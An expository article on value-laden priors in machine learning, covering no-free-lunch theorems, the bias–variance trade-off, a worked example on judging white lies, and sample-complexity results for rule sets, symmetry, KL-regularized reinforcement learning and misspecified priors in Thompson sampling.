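# Value-laden priors in machine learning: how much data they save and when they harm generalisation

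## Priors, values and the bias–variance trade-off

A value-laden prior is an assumption about what is good, permitted, fair or normal in a society, which a designer gives a machine learning system in advance of the data it learns from. A designer might give a software agent a rule against deceiving people before it practises its task, require a credit model to approve men and women at equal rates, or begin a language model's training with documents that describe a well-behaved assistant. Such assumptions can replace examples, which are expensive when each one is a considered human judgement, and can guide the system in situations the examples don't cover. Both benefits depend on the assumption being right, or nearly so. A wrong assumption moves the system away from the correct answer, and in unfamiliar situations this may go unnoticed. The statistical theory of this trade-off applies to moral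 assumptions in the same way as to any others.

### Why a learner needs assumptions

A learning algorithm takes examples and returns a rule for cases it has not seen. The examples do not logically determine that rule, so the learner also relies on an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that every learner needs such a bias.

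Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with a person who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, based only on how the earlier bowls tasted. Three days allow eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. "Expect more of the same" therefore makes the same number of mistakes across the eight histories as "expect the opposite". Knowing the features of the bowls does not help. Suppose there are eight kinds of bowl, differing in temperature, colour and smell, and the learner has tasted six. There are four possible labellings of the other two, and any prediction is wholly right under one, half right under two and wholly wrong under one.

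*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example of how strongly an unstated preference can affect a prediction. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range, and it is known to map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible values at 0. Most people would still guess that the function leaves every number unchanged. Yet x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taken modulo 19, fits just as well and maps 0 to 9. The usual advice to choose from a small family of functions does not decide between the two, because modulo 19 there are 361 straight lines and also 361 cubics that begin with x³ − 4x².

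Wolpert concluded from this that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average gives every logically possible world the same weight, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If both labels for the next bowl of oatmeal are equally likely whatever came before, earlier bowls give no information about it. They accept a weaker conclusion that does not need this assumption, namely that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. They add that many standard algorithms do not work from data alone, because they also take a set of assumptions that the user supplies.

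The first of those assumptions cannot come from experience. Picking a bias because it worked on earlier problems is itself a learning problem, and Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies to it. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature carries one fixed function and survives each day only if that function gives the right answer. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

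Learners do well in practice because real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that real datasets compress well, while almost all random ones do not. They rearranged tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision, and the networks still generalised. A general preference for simple answers therefore helps on many real problems. However, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports cases in which networks with components tuned to a particular dataset generalised better by learning more complex solutions. A preference for simplicity also does little to settle moral questions, since "never lie" and "lie whenever it spares someone pain" are both short rules.

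### Priors, constraints and two kinds of error

Strictly, a prior is an inductive bias expressed as a probability distribution over possible answers, fixed before any data arrive. It is misspecified when it differs from the distribution that the true answers come from. People also use "prior" loosely for any assumption that a designer builds in or teaches beforehand. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, list many such assumptions, including network architecture, penalties on certain solutions and pretraining on other data, and call them all "training data in disguise".

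Enough contrary data can override a soft constraint but not a hard one. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, compared the two by fitting polynomials to three problems of varying complexity. The hard constraint was a second-order polynomial, which can bend only once. A fifteenth-order polynomial could take almost any shape. The soft constraint was a fifteenth-order polynomial with a penalty that grew with the order of each term, so it bent only when fitting the data required it. The soft constraint matched or beat the other two models on every problem and at every dataset size. Wilson also cites work on physical symmetries, in which a soft preference for a symmetry often did as well as building it in, and did much better where the symmetry was only approximate.

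He concludes from this that hard constraints are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. But the evidence is about accuracy, and a designer may want a moral rule to be hard for other reasons, such as preventing a batch of malicious examples from erasing it.

The price of an assumption shows up as one of two kinds of error. Imagine training the same learner many times, each time on a fresh sample from the same source. Its answers scatter, because each sample is a little different, and statisticians call the size of the scatter the variance. The average of all the answers may also miss the truth because the learner's assumptions are off, and that miss is the statistical bias. The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of the statistical bias plus the variance. Strong assumptions shrink the variance, since the learner leans less on its particular sample, but they add statistical bias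 if they are wrong. (The everyday sense of "bias", meaning prejudice, is a separate matter. A strong inductive bias that happens to be correct produces no statistical bias at all.)

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. A prior saves data when it lowers this number.

### How values enter learning

Values can be the thing a model learns. Researchers collect people's verdicts on actions and train a model to predict the verdicts on new ones. There is a right answer here, namely what those people would say, and so a prior about morality can be accurate or inaccurate in the ordinary statistical sense. (Inferring values from what people do, instead of from what they say, runs into a no-free-lunch result of its own.)

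Values can also constrain learning when the thing being predicted is not itself a value. Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan, but the law or its own policy rules out predictors that treat two groups differently. *Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, 2025) interprets a fairness requirement like this as part of the goal, refining what counts as a good predictor. The requirement could also be read as an assumption about the world that helps the learner fill gaps in its data. If it is part of the goal, the bank has accepted some loss of accuracy on repayment, whereas if it is an assumption, lost accuracy is a sign that the assumption is false. The requirement can be expected to save data on the repayment task only if it is an assumption about the world and is close to true.

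Values may also enter, less obviously, through the designer's choice of algorithm, though philosophers disagree about whether they must. Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2024 that they must, because data never settle a general conclusion. Every algorithm therefore relies on canons of inference, such as simplicity or agreement with accepted theory, and in her view the choice of canons ultimately rests on social and political values. One of her examples is a sleeping drug whose trials did not account for differences between men's and women's metabolisms, so women ended up taking too much. Treating the male body as the standard case had looked like mere simplicity. Ravit Dotan reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from the no-free-lunch theorems. Dotan argued that accuracy gives no grounds for choosing between hypotheses without prior assumptions, and that other scientific virtues could justify a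 choice only through their connection to accuracy. Non-scientific values are then the natural candidates for making the choice.

Sterkenburg agrees with both arguments that something must fill the gap, but he thinks it can be a factual belief about the subject rather than a social value. For example, a chemist who believes that each crystalline substance has a single form, and who finds that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form, will expect the same of every other sample. David Hume's argument about induction suggests that nothing ultimately justifies the chemist's belief, but moral values would not justify it either, or they would have solved Hume's problem. Some arguments for general learning rules also do not depend on anyone's politics. One is the theorem that, given enough data, the candidate with the fewest training errors in a limited set will perform nearly as well as the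 best candidate in that set.

Sterkenburg nevertheless accepts much of the conclusion because of how people build these systems in practice. His example is a 1989 program by Yann LeCun and colleagues that read handwritten digits. Its design encoded knowledge about images, for example that a detector useful in one corner of a picture is probably useful in another. LeCun's group also had to choose how to score errors, the shape of each artificial neuron's response and a set of starting weights. They made many of these choices for convenience, because the evidence did not settle them. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience should count as a value in the way that ethical and social values do. He does think that ethical and social values affect the choice of problem and data (here, postcodes from mail passing through Buffalo, New York), and he doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the algorithm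 from these surrounding choices. He also sets aside what many regard as the strongest argument on Johnson's side, that deciding how much error to tolerate means weighing the harm that errors do.

An assumption adopted for moral reasons affects data needs and generalisation in the same way as one adopted for convenience. It reduces error if it fits the cases at hand and increases error if it does not.

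### An example: how acceptable is a white lie?

Suppose a learner must estimate how acceptable the people of a town find white lies, on a numerical scale. It collects n judgements, which scatter around the town's true average with variance σ². If it uses their mean as its estimate, its expected squared error is σ²/n.

A learner with a prior starts from a guess that counts as much as k judgements. After n real judgements, its estimate is a weighted average in which the guess has weight k/(k+n) and the mean of the real judgements has weight n/(k+n). This is the standard Bayesian result when both the judgements and the prior follow normal distributions. *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (Jones, Trangucci and Chen, 2020) uses this model to introduce a prior's effective sample size, the number of observations the prior is worth.

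Let δ be the distance between the guess and the truth. The guess pulls the estimate off target by kδ/(k+n), which is the statistical bias. The scatter in the judgements contributes a variance of nσ²/(k+n)². Squaring the bias and adding the variance gives

expected squared error = (k²δ² + nσ²) / (k+n)²

Comparing this with σ²/n and rearranging shows that the prior helps as long as

δ² < σ²(1/n + 2/k).

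In the table, σ² = 1 and k = 10. The last column replaces the prior with a hard constraint, so the learner keeps its guess regardless of what people tell it.

| Judgements (n) | No prior | Prior off by 0.3 | Prior off by 0.6 | Hard constraint off by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.083 | 0.306 | 0.360 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.062 | 0.182 | 0.360 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.360 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.360 |

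A guess that is off by 0.3 helps at every n. With ten judgements, it lowers the error to a level that would otherwise take 21. A guess that is off by 0.6 helps only up to n = 6, after which the learner would do better without it. The proportional harm is greatest at around 22 judgements, where the error is about a quarter larger than it would be without the prior, and then slowly fades as the data outweigh the guess. Goyal and Bengio remark that the imperfections of a prior show most on large datasets. In this example, that is fully true only of the hard constraint, whose error stays at δ² however many people the learner asks. With a guess that is off by 0.6, the hard constraint beats having no prior only when there are one or two judgements.

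Whether a prior does harm depends on its confidence as well as its error. The same guess, off by the same 0.6, would help at every n if it counted as five judgements instead of ten. Giving a prior the weight of k judgements implies that its error is about σ/√k, which is 0.32 for ten judgements. On average, the prior never does harm if its true error is less than about 1.4 times that figure. Anyone who writes down a moral assumption for a machine is therefore making a claim about how sure they are, as well as a claim about morality.

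This is also why a single figure for what a prior is worth can mislead. Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, simulated the same kind of problem with a prior that nominally counted as four observations. When the prior was centred exactly on the truth, it was worth about six. When its centre was off by two standard deviations of a single observation, using it had the same effect as losing about 9 of the learner's 20 data points. It also roughly doubled the error on their measure, which adds the learner's remaining uncertainty to its squared error. (Under the simpler formula above, the error nearly triples.) Yet Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, complain that most methods of calculating a prior's worth in observations treat every prior as beneficial.

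### What distribution shift adds

So far the learner has had data on the very thing it must estimate, but such data is often unavailable. Under distribution shift, the cases a system meets in use come from a different source than its training data and are called out of distribution. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare (2026)* distinguishes several kinds. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same, as when a model trained on office disputes has to judge hospital disputes by the same standards. Under label shift, the outcomes become more or less common but look the same when they occur, as when a disease is more frequent in one hospital than in another. Under concept shift, the relation itself changes, as can happen when medicine adopts new treatment protocols or public opinion changes on a moral question.

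In the white-lie example, suppose the learner's guess covers lies in general and is off by only 0.1 for everyday ones. A thousand judgements about everyday lies agree with it well. The learner then has to rate a lie that protects someone from a violent pursuer. Nobody has given it a judgement on this lie, and its guess is off by 1.5. With n = 0, the formula leaves an error of δ², or 2.25, whatever the size of k. That is more than twice the error from asking one passer-by. A soft constraint behaves like a hard one where there are no data to correct it, and the thousand judgements about everyday lies would not have revealed the problem.

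Leaving the prior out does not solve this, since the learner must still extrapolate somehow. AISafety.info gives the example of a person who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines and extends the last segment to predict the future. The curve is good near the data and improves with more data, but beyond the data it falls for ever, whereas people's energy goes up and down. The site concludes that an AI system learning what people care about should have an inductive bias towards human values, so that it does not go wrong in cases its data do not cover. This is the best argument for a value-laden prior, but it holds only if the prior is closer to the truth in those cases than whatever the system would have extrapolated without it. More generally, Goyal and Bengio argue that nothing can be said about performance on a new distribution without new assumptions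 about how it relates to the old one.

Training data may not even be enough to tell which learners will cope with shifted data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning (2020)* derived this effect mathematically in a simplified model of a neural network. Evidence from real data is less uniform. *WILDS (2020)*, a benchmark built from naturally occurring shifts, found that performance varied only slightly more on shifted cases than on familiar ones. Excluding two datasets with small test groups, the average standard deviation was 2.6% on shifted cases and 2.0% on familiar ones. The difference may be small because the benchmark supplied training data from several sources and a shifted sample for choosing between models.

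A designer without such samples can still hedge by choosing a prior with heavier tails, meaning one that leaves more probability on answers far from the most probable one. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning? (2025)* studies models that pick up a task from examples in their input. It bounds their error on a new mix of tasks by their error on the training mix multiplied by a factor that measures how far the two mixes differ. That factor grows more slowly under a heavier-tailed prior, but the heavier tails also make the model less accurate on the ordinary cases it trained for.

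## Theorems on the data a correct prior saves

In the white-lie example, a guess saved data by replacing a number of judgements. A designer can also save data by limiting the rules that the learner may consider. If the right rule is still among them, the learner needs fewer examples to find it, and theorists have worked out how many fewer for some kinds of assumption.

### A finite set of rules

Suppose a learner must choose from a finite set H containing |H| rules, one of which is always right. It sees n examples, all independent draws from one source, and picks any rule that agrees with every example. The chosen rule will probably do well on new cases from the same source if

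n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Here ε is the error rate the designer will tolerate. The symbol δ, which was a distance in the white-lie example, is now the allowed chance of failure. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) credits the proof to David Haussler.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one agrees with all n examples is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the bound.

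Suppose ten yes/no features describe each action, such as whether it deceives someone, breaks a promise or saves a life. A designer assumes that an action is wrong whenever it has any feature from a certain list, but doesn't know which features are on the list. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists, so 199 examples suffice when ε = δ = 0.05. A learner with no assumption has to consider all 2^1024 ways of sorting the 1,024 possible descriptions into right and wrong, which raises the bound to 14,256 examples, about 72 times as many. An eleventh feature would raise the bound to 213 examples with the assumption and 28,452 without it.

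These numbers of examples are sufficient, but fewer may be enough. If all 1,024 descriptions were equally common, a learner with no assumption would on average have seen 95% of them after about 3,100 examples, and could have memorised their verdicts. The bound is higher because it holds for any source of examples, even if the learner picks the worst rule that fits them.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) connects the theorem with Occam's razor. A list of features takes ten bits to write down, whereas an arbitrary sorting of the descriptions takes 1,024, and when rules take that many bits, some bad ones will fit the examples by luck. The designer also only has to decide which rules to consider, and doesn't have to give each one a probability as a Bayesian would. But the theorem assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples,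 so a learner that has met its 5% target on office disputes has no guarantee on hospital disputes.

### What an exception does

The bound also requires one of the rules to be exactly right. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) lists this as one of its two assumptions, along with the finiteness of the set. Suppose people condemn ordinary lies but accept a lie that saves a life. No list can express this, because including deception condemns the life-saving lie and leaving it out permits ordinary lies.

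The damage depends on how the learner chooses its list. One natural method starts with all ten features on the list and removes every feature of any action that people accept. If some list is exactly right, this method never removes a feature that belongs on it. With the exception for life-saving lies, a single accepted lie of this kind removes deception from the list, and the learner then accepts every lie that has no other listed feature. If one action in a hundred is an accepted life-saving lie, a sample of 199 actions has about an 86% chance of containing at least one.

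A more cautious learner picks the list that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, which takes more data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the original bound only has to rule out bad rules that make no mistakes on the sample, while the general one has to estimate the error rate of every rule in the set. The number of examples therefore grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. With 2,125 examples, the measured error rates of all 1,024 lists are within 5 percentage points of the true ones with 95% confidence, so the chosen list's error rate is at most 10 points higher than the best list's.

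Even the best list makes some errors. If it includes deception, it is wrong about life-saving lies, which are 1% of actions, and no amount of data will remove that error. The error is small by the theorem's measure, which depends only on how many cases are wrong and not on what is at stake in them.

The designer can also loosen the assumption, which requires less extra data than one might expect. The table uses the same ten features and the original bound.

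| What the designer assumes | Number of rules | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature on an unknown list makes an action wrong | 2^10 | 199 |
| The same, but any feature on a second unknown list excuses the action | at most 2^20 | 338 |
| The same as the first row, but each feature may excuse any of the others | at most 2^100 | 1,447 |
| Nothing | 2^1024 | 14,256 |

The second row can handle the life-saving lie, though it would let saving a life excuse everything else as well. The third row can let saving a life excuse deception but not, say, torture, and it still needs only about a tenth of the data that a learner with no assumption needs. A designer who suspects that there are exceptions, without knowing what they are, can therefore leave room for them and keep most of the saving. (The bound counts examples only. Finding a rule that fits them may take a great deal of computation.)

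### Learning the assumption from other tasks

So far the designer has supplied the set of rules. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011, first published in 2000), Baxter asked when a learner can find a good set for itself. Ebtekar and colleagues' counting argument shows that it cannot if past problems carry no information about future ones. Baxter assumes that they do carry such information, because all the tasks come from a common source, which he calls an environment.

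In his model, the learner receives n tasks, some examples of each, and a family of candidate rule sets. It looks for one set that contains a good rule for every task. In his handwriting example, a program that straightens slightly rotated characters makes every letter easier to recognise, so it is worth learning once and reusing. With moral judgements, each town's judgements could be a task. The towns might attend to the same features of an action and differ only in how much weight they give each one.

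Baxter analyses a neural network that computes k features shared by all tasks. The shared part has W adjustable weights, and each task adds a few of its own. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed per task grows as k + W/n, where n is the number of tasks learned together. Ignoring constants, with k = 10 and W = 10,000, a task learned alone needs 10,010 units of data, each of 100 tasks learned together needs 110, and each of 1,000 needs 20. Once the features are known, a new task needs only about k units.

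The total over all tasks is nk + W, so someone who cares about a single town saves nothing overall, because finding the features still takes data from other towns. Learning the bias is worthwhile when those data are cheap to collect or already exist, or when many of the tasks matter in their own right. The gain is largest when good features are few but hard to find, so that W is much larger than k. If there are no shared features to learn, W is zero and extra tasks don't help.

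Carrying the features over to a new task is harder than sharing them among a fixed set of tasks. To cover new tasks, Baxter's theorem requires the number of training tasks itself to grow roughly in proportion to W/ε². Sharing features among a hundred towns could help those towns a good deal and still give no guarantee for the next one. Even with enough tasks, the theorem guarantees only average performance across tasks. If the best available rule has an average error rate of 2% across towns, as many as one town in five could have an error rate of 10% or more, and a town with unusual norms is a likely candidate.

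The designer must still choose the family of rule sets, which Baxter calls the hyper-bias, and if no set in the family is good, data will not help. He argues that this choice is often much easier, since the designer need only say that some useful features exist. He reports an earlier experiment with Peter Bartlett in which a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters worked, without further adjustment, for learning 2,600 others.

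### Symmetry

Theorists have measured the data savings from symmetry more exactly than those from most other assumptions. A problem has a symmetry when some change to the input does not alter the right answer. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a shift to the left. Impartiality has the same form, since it requires the verdict on a dispute to stay the same when two of the people swap places. All such changes together form a group, which means that they include the reverse of each change and the result of making any two in a row. Five people can swap places in 120 ways, including the one that leaves everyone in place.

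In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) calculated the saving for a standard method that predicts from a new case's similarity to earlier ones and penalises jagged answers. When the group of symmetries is finite, building it in multiplies the effective number of examples by the size of the group. Five people can be ordered in 120 ways, so under the theorem's conditions, 50 disputes among them would be worth 6,000 to an impartial learner.

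When the group is continuous, as with rotations through any angle, the number of dimensions also falls. Suppose the learner must predict a quantity at each point on a globe, and the quantity depends only on latitude. The problem then effectively has one dimension instead of two. In the theorem the error shrinks as n^(−s/(s + d/2)), where d is the number of dimensions and s measures how smooth the true function is. With s = 2, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many examples in two dimensions and about 18 times as many in one.

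Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method can beat these rates in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Much as with lists of features, the gain comes from having less to learn. For a finite group of size |G|, only about one in |G| of the building blocks that the method combines to form its answers respects the symmetry.

The full gain may appear only with a lot of data. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) studies inputs of d numbers that can be reordered without changing the answer. If only cyclic shifts of the whole sequence are allowed, the eventual gain is just d, but it appears with little data. If the numbers can shift separately within small blocks, the eventual gain is far larger but requires more data. In simulations with 12 numbers, blocks of two (a group of 64 changes) needed more data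 to show an improvement than blocks of six (a group of 36). The group of all d! rearrangements has the largest gain and can require the most data to reach it, although part of the gain may appear sooner. Impartiality among many people resembles this last case, so the figure of 6,000 disputes is probably too high for a sample of 50.

Symmetry reduces the number of examples needed to reach a given error, but a hard problem remains hard. If the answer can change abruptly in any direction, within some limit on steepness, Bietti and colleagues' rate for inputs of 12 numbers implies that halving the error takes about 90 times as many examples, with or without the symmetry.

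A designer doesn't always have to know the symmetry in advance. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds an unknown symmetry from the data and matches the best possible sample complexity for a learner that already knows the symmetry. The true symmetry group must lie inside a known finite group and make up at least a certain fraction of it, and the sample-complexity guarantee covers only problems with a finite number of features. As in Baxter's model, the designer supplies a family of possible assumptions and the learner uses the data to select one.

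Moral symmetries are often only approximate. Most people think a parent may favour their own child, for instance, which breaks strict impartiality. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, compared enforcing exact and approximate symmetry on an existing model by averaging its answers over transformed versions of the input. For a sufficiently rich class of models, exact symmetry requires all |G| versions. Approximate symmetry requires a number proportional to log|G|/ε, where ε is now the share of the original asymmetry that may remain. For ten people swapping places, exact symmetry would require 3,628,800 versions, while about 400 would remove nine tenths of the asymmetry on average.

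This result is about how much work it takes to enforce a symmetry, and it doesn't show that an approximate symmetry needs fewer examples. The gap is also specific to averaging, since Soleymani and colleagues achieve exact symmetry without going through the whole group. A later section describes an experiment in which the symmetry is wrong.

### A reference policy as a prior

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions score well under a reward function. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A designer can give the agent a prior by choosing a reference policy and penalising the agent for departing from it. When developers train language models this way, the reference policy is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. If earlier training made that model honest, the penalty favours honesty.

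The usual penalty for departing from the reference policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. It is calculated from the logarithm of the ratio between each action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy. These logarithms are averaged over the actions that the new policy takes, then multiplied by a number β that sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for a policy identical to the reference. If the reference policy lies 1% of the time, the penalty for a policy that always lies is β × ln 100, or about 4.6β.

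Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising reward under this penalty amounts to updating a prior. The reference policy is the prior and the reward acts as the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) writes out the result: the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

reference probability × e^(reward/β).

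Suppose again that the reference policy lies 1% of the time, and that a lie earns one more point of reward than the truth. The best policy then lies 2.7% of the time with β = 1 and 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1. If the reference policy never lies, no reward can make the best policy lie, so the prior acts as a hard constraint.

In the white-lie example, the guess had less influence as more judgements came in. With a fixed β, by contrast, more trials improve the agent's estimate of its situation but do not weaken the reference policy's influence.

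### How much data the penalty saves

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, settled how much data such an agent needs in a simple setting. Let K be the number of combinations of a situation and an action, and let H, which was a set of rules above, now be the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. The agent's policy may fall short of the best total score, penalty included, by at most ε. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is

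KH³ / (ε · max{ε, β}).

Without the penalty, the corresponding number of samples is KH³/ε². At ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the penalty cuts this number tenfold, from 10,000KH³ to 1,000KH³.

The penalty saves data by reducing the loss that a small error causes. Suppose the agent misjudges the value of its actions by a small amount x. Without the penalty, it may then choose a slightly worse action and lose about x. With the penalty, the policy changes smoothly, and a small change from the best policy loses very little, so the loss is about x²/β. To keep the loss below ε, the agent needs x to be about √(εβ) instead of ε. The number of samples needed grows as 1/x², so it falls from 1/ε² to 1/(εβ). In Liu's simulations, losses fell at the slow rate while data were scarce and at the fast rate afterwards, as the theorem predicts.

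The theorem applies only when the situations are few enough to list in a table, the agent knows the rewards beforehand, and it has a simulator that shows what any action would lead to in any situation. Liu also proves that no algorithm can do better, as long as ε is not too large compared with H and H²/β.

The quality of the reference policy doesn't appear in the formula. An agent with a dishonest reference policy saves as much data as one with an honest reference policy, because the penalty also changes the target. Each agent quickly approaches the best policy by its own standard, whether or not that standard is good. When β is very large, the agent needs no data, because the reference policy is already close enough to the target.

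For the same reason, the saving disappears if the designer uses the penalty only to find the policy that would be best without it. Liu notes that when the reference policy treats all actions alike, the penalised and unpenalised optima can differ by as much as βH times the logarithm of the number of actions. To keep that gap below ε, the designer must make β smaller than ε. With ε = 0.01, a horizon of 10 and four actions, β can be at most about 0.0007. The larger of ε and β is then ε, so the formula returns to KH³/ε². The saving is available to a designer who wants the agent to stay close to the reference policy for its own sake, and not only as a means to reward. Sterkenburg drew the same distinction for fairness requirements.

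### When the agent must gather its own data

Without a simulator, the content of the reference policy matters. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof that the KL penalty improves the rate from 1/ε² to 1/ε in one-step problems. These include a standard model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a language model's answers. The paper's algorithm first collects feedback on answers drawn from the reference policy. The amount of data it needs depends on that policy's coverage, meaning how well the reward for all other answers can be estimated from feedback on the policy's typical ones.

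If a value-laden reference policy almost never lies, people almost never get to rate a lie, so the learner finds out little about when they would accept one. The stronger the value in the prior, the less evidence the learner collects about exceptions to that value.

The fast rate also holds when the penalty averages over the reference policy's actions instead of the new policy's. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that learn from a fixed set of past data, and finds that the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

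A designer might also draw on several reference policies, perhaps from different moral traditions. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution for a weighted sum of penalties, in which the combined prior is a weighted geometric mean of the reference policies. If two equally weighted policies give an action probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, the combination gives it 1%, before rescaling to make the probabilities sum to one. An ordinary average would give it about 5%. If any policy gives an action zero probability, the combination does too, however small the weight the designer assigns to that policy. The paper's guarantees on how much data is needed assume a finite set of possible reward functions and good coverage by the reference policies.

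### What the theorems assume

Nobody proved any of these theorems for moral content. Baxter had character and face recognition in mind, and the work on symmetry draws its examples from images, molecules and physics. The theorems would also apply to moral judgements that met the same conditions, but the proofs don't show whether any do.

Some of the conditions look doubtful. The bound for a finite set of rules assumes verdicts without noise, but people make slips and disagree. If 5% of verdicts are slips, the chance that a sample of 199 contains none is about one in 27,000, so the learner will probably find no list that fits. The bound also assumes that the ten features include everything that matters to the verdict. The symmetry theorems of Tahmasebi and Jegelka allow noisy answers, but they require the true function to respect the symmetry exactly. Baxter's main theorems don't require any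 rule set to be perfect, but they require old and new tasks to come from one environment. Liu's theorem takes the rewards as known, but in moral problems the rewards are often what people dispute.

The 2024 analysis by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to addressing human values, because its learner must infer the reward from people's ratings. The true reward function must still belong to a set that the designer specified beforehand. The proof uses the size of that set and the range of the rewards, and it would be the same if people rated an answer's layout instead of its honesty.

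## Theorems on the cost of a wrong prior

In the white-lie example, the learner received judgements whatever it had guessed, so enough of them could outweigh a wrong guess. A learner that acts on its guesses sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a wrong prior both lowers its reward and affects which evidence it collects.

### Learning by acting

The simplest version of this situation is the bandit problem. A learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, and after each choice it observes only the payoff of the chosen option.

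Suppose an assistant handles patients' questions about their medicines. It can refer a question to a pharmacist, which satisfies half of all patients, or answer it directly. Direct answers satisfy three quarters of patients in some clinics and one quarter in others, and the assistant doesn't know which kind it is in.

William Thompson proposed a method for such problems in 1933, with clinical trials in mind. Thompson sampling works as follows:

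1. The learner starts with a prior over the possible situations, say 50% for each kind of clinic.
2. It draws one situation at random, using its current probabilities.
3. It takes the action that would be best in that situation.
4. It observes the payoff, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and returns to step 2.

The assistant therefore has a 50% chance of answering the first question directly. If it does, the probability it assigns to being in a favourable clinic rises to 75% if the patient is satisfied and falls to 25% if the patient is dissatisfied. It learns nothing from a referral, because referrals do equally well in both kinds of clinic. In general, the learner picks each option with a probability equal to the probability it currently assigns to that option being best, so it experiments when it is unsure and stops when it is confident.

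### A bound for short tasks

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, worked out how much reward Thompson sampling can lose by starting from the wrong prior. Each task comes from a true distribution, and they compare a learner that has this distribution as its prior with one that has a different prior. Over H steps, the expected total rewards of the two learners differ by at most

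2H² · TV · B.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. If half of all clinics are favourable and the designer's prior puts that share at 45%, TV is 0.05. B is the largest possible gap between the average payoffs of the best and worst options.

With H = 10 and B = 1, a TV distance of 0.001 causes a loss of at most 0.2 points out of the 10 at stake over the whole task. At a distance of 0.05, the bound is 10, the full amount at stake, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2H), which for a task of 1,000 steps means below 0.0005.

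One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the learners can choose differently. Their probabilities change as data come in, but on average stay within twice the original distance of each other. The learners therefore have at most a 2·TV chance of choosing differently at each step, and at most a 2H·TV chance over the whole task. The other factor of H comes from the size of the possible loss, because once the learners have chosen differently, all their later choices may differ too, and the learner with the wrong prior can lose up to B on each of the H steps.

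Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the square of H is unavoidable in the worst case. They describe a task with many ordinary options, one of which pays almost 1 while the others pay almost nothing. One extra option has a small probability ε of paying exactly 1, which would make it the best. Otherwise it pays very little, but the exact amount identifies the good ordinary option.

A learner with the right prior has about an ε chance of trying the extra option at each step. Trying it reveals the best option, and the learner then earns nearly 1 on every remaining step. Over H steps, its expected reward is about εH²/2. A learner whose prior gives the extra option no chance of being best never tries it, guesses among the ordinary options and earns almost nothing. The two priors are only ε apart, so the loss is about a quarter of the bound.

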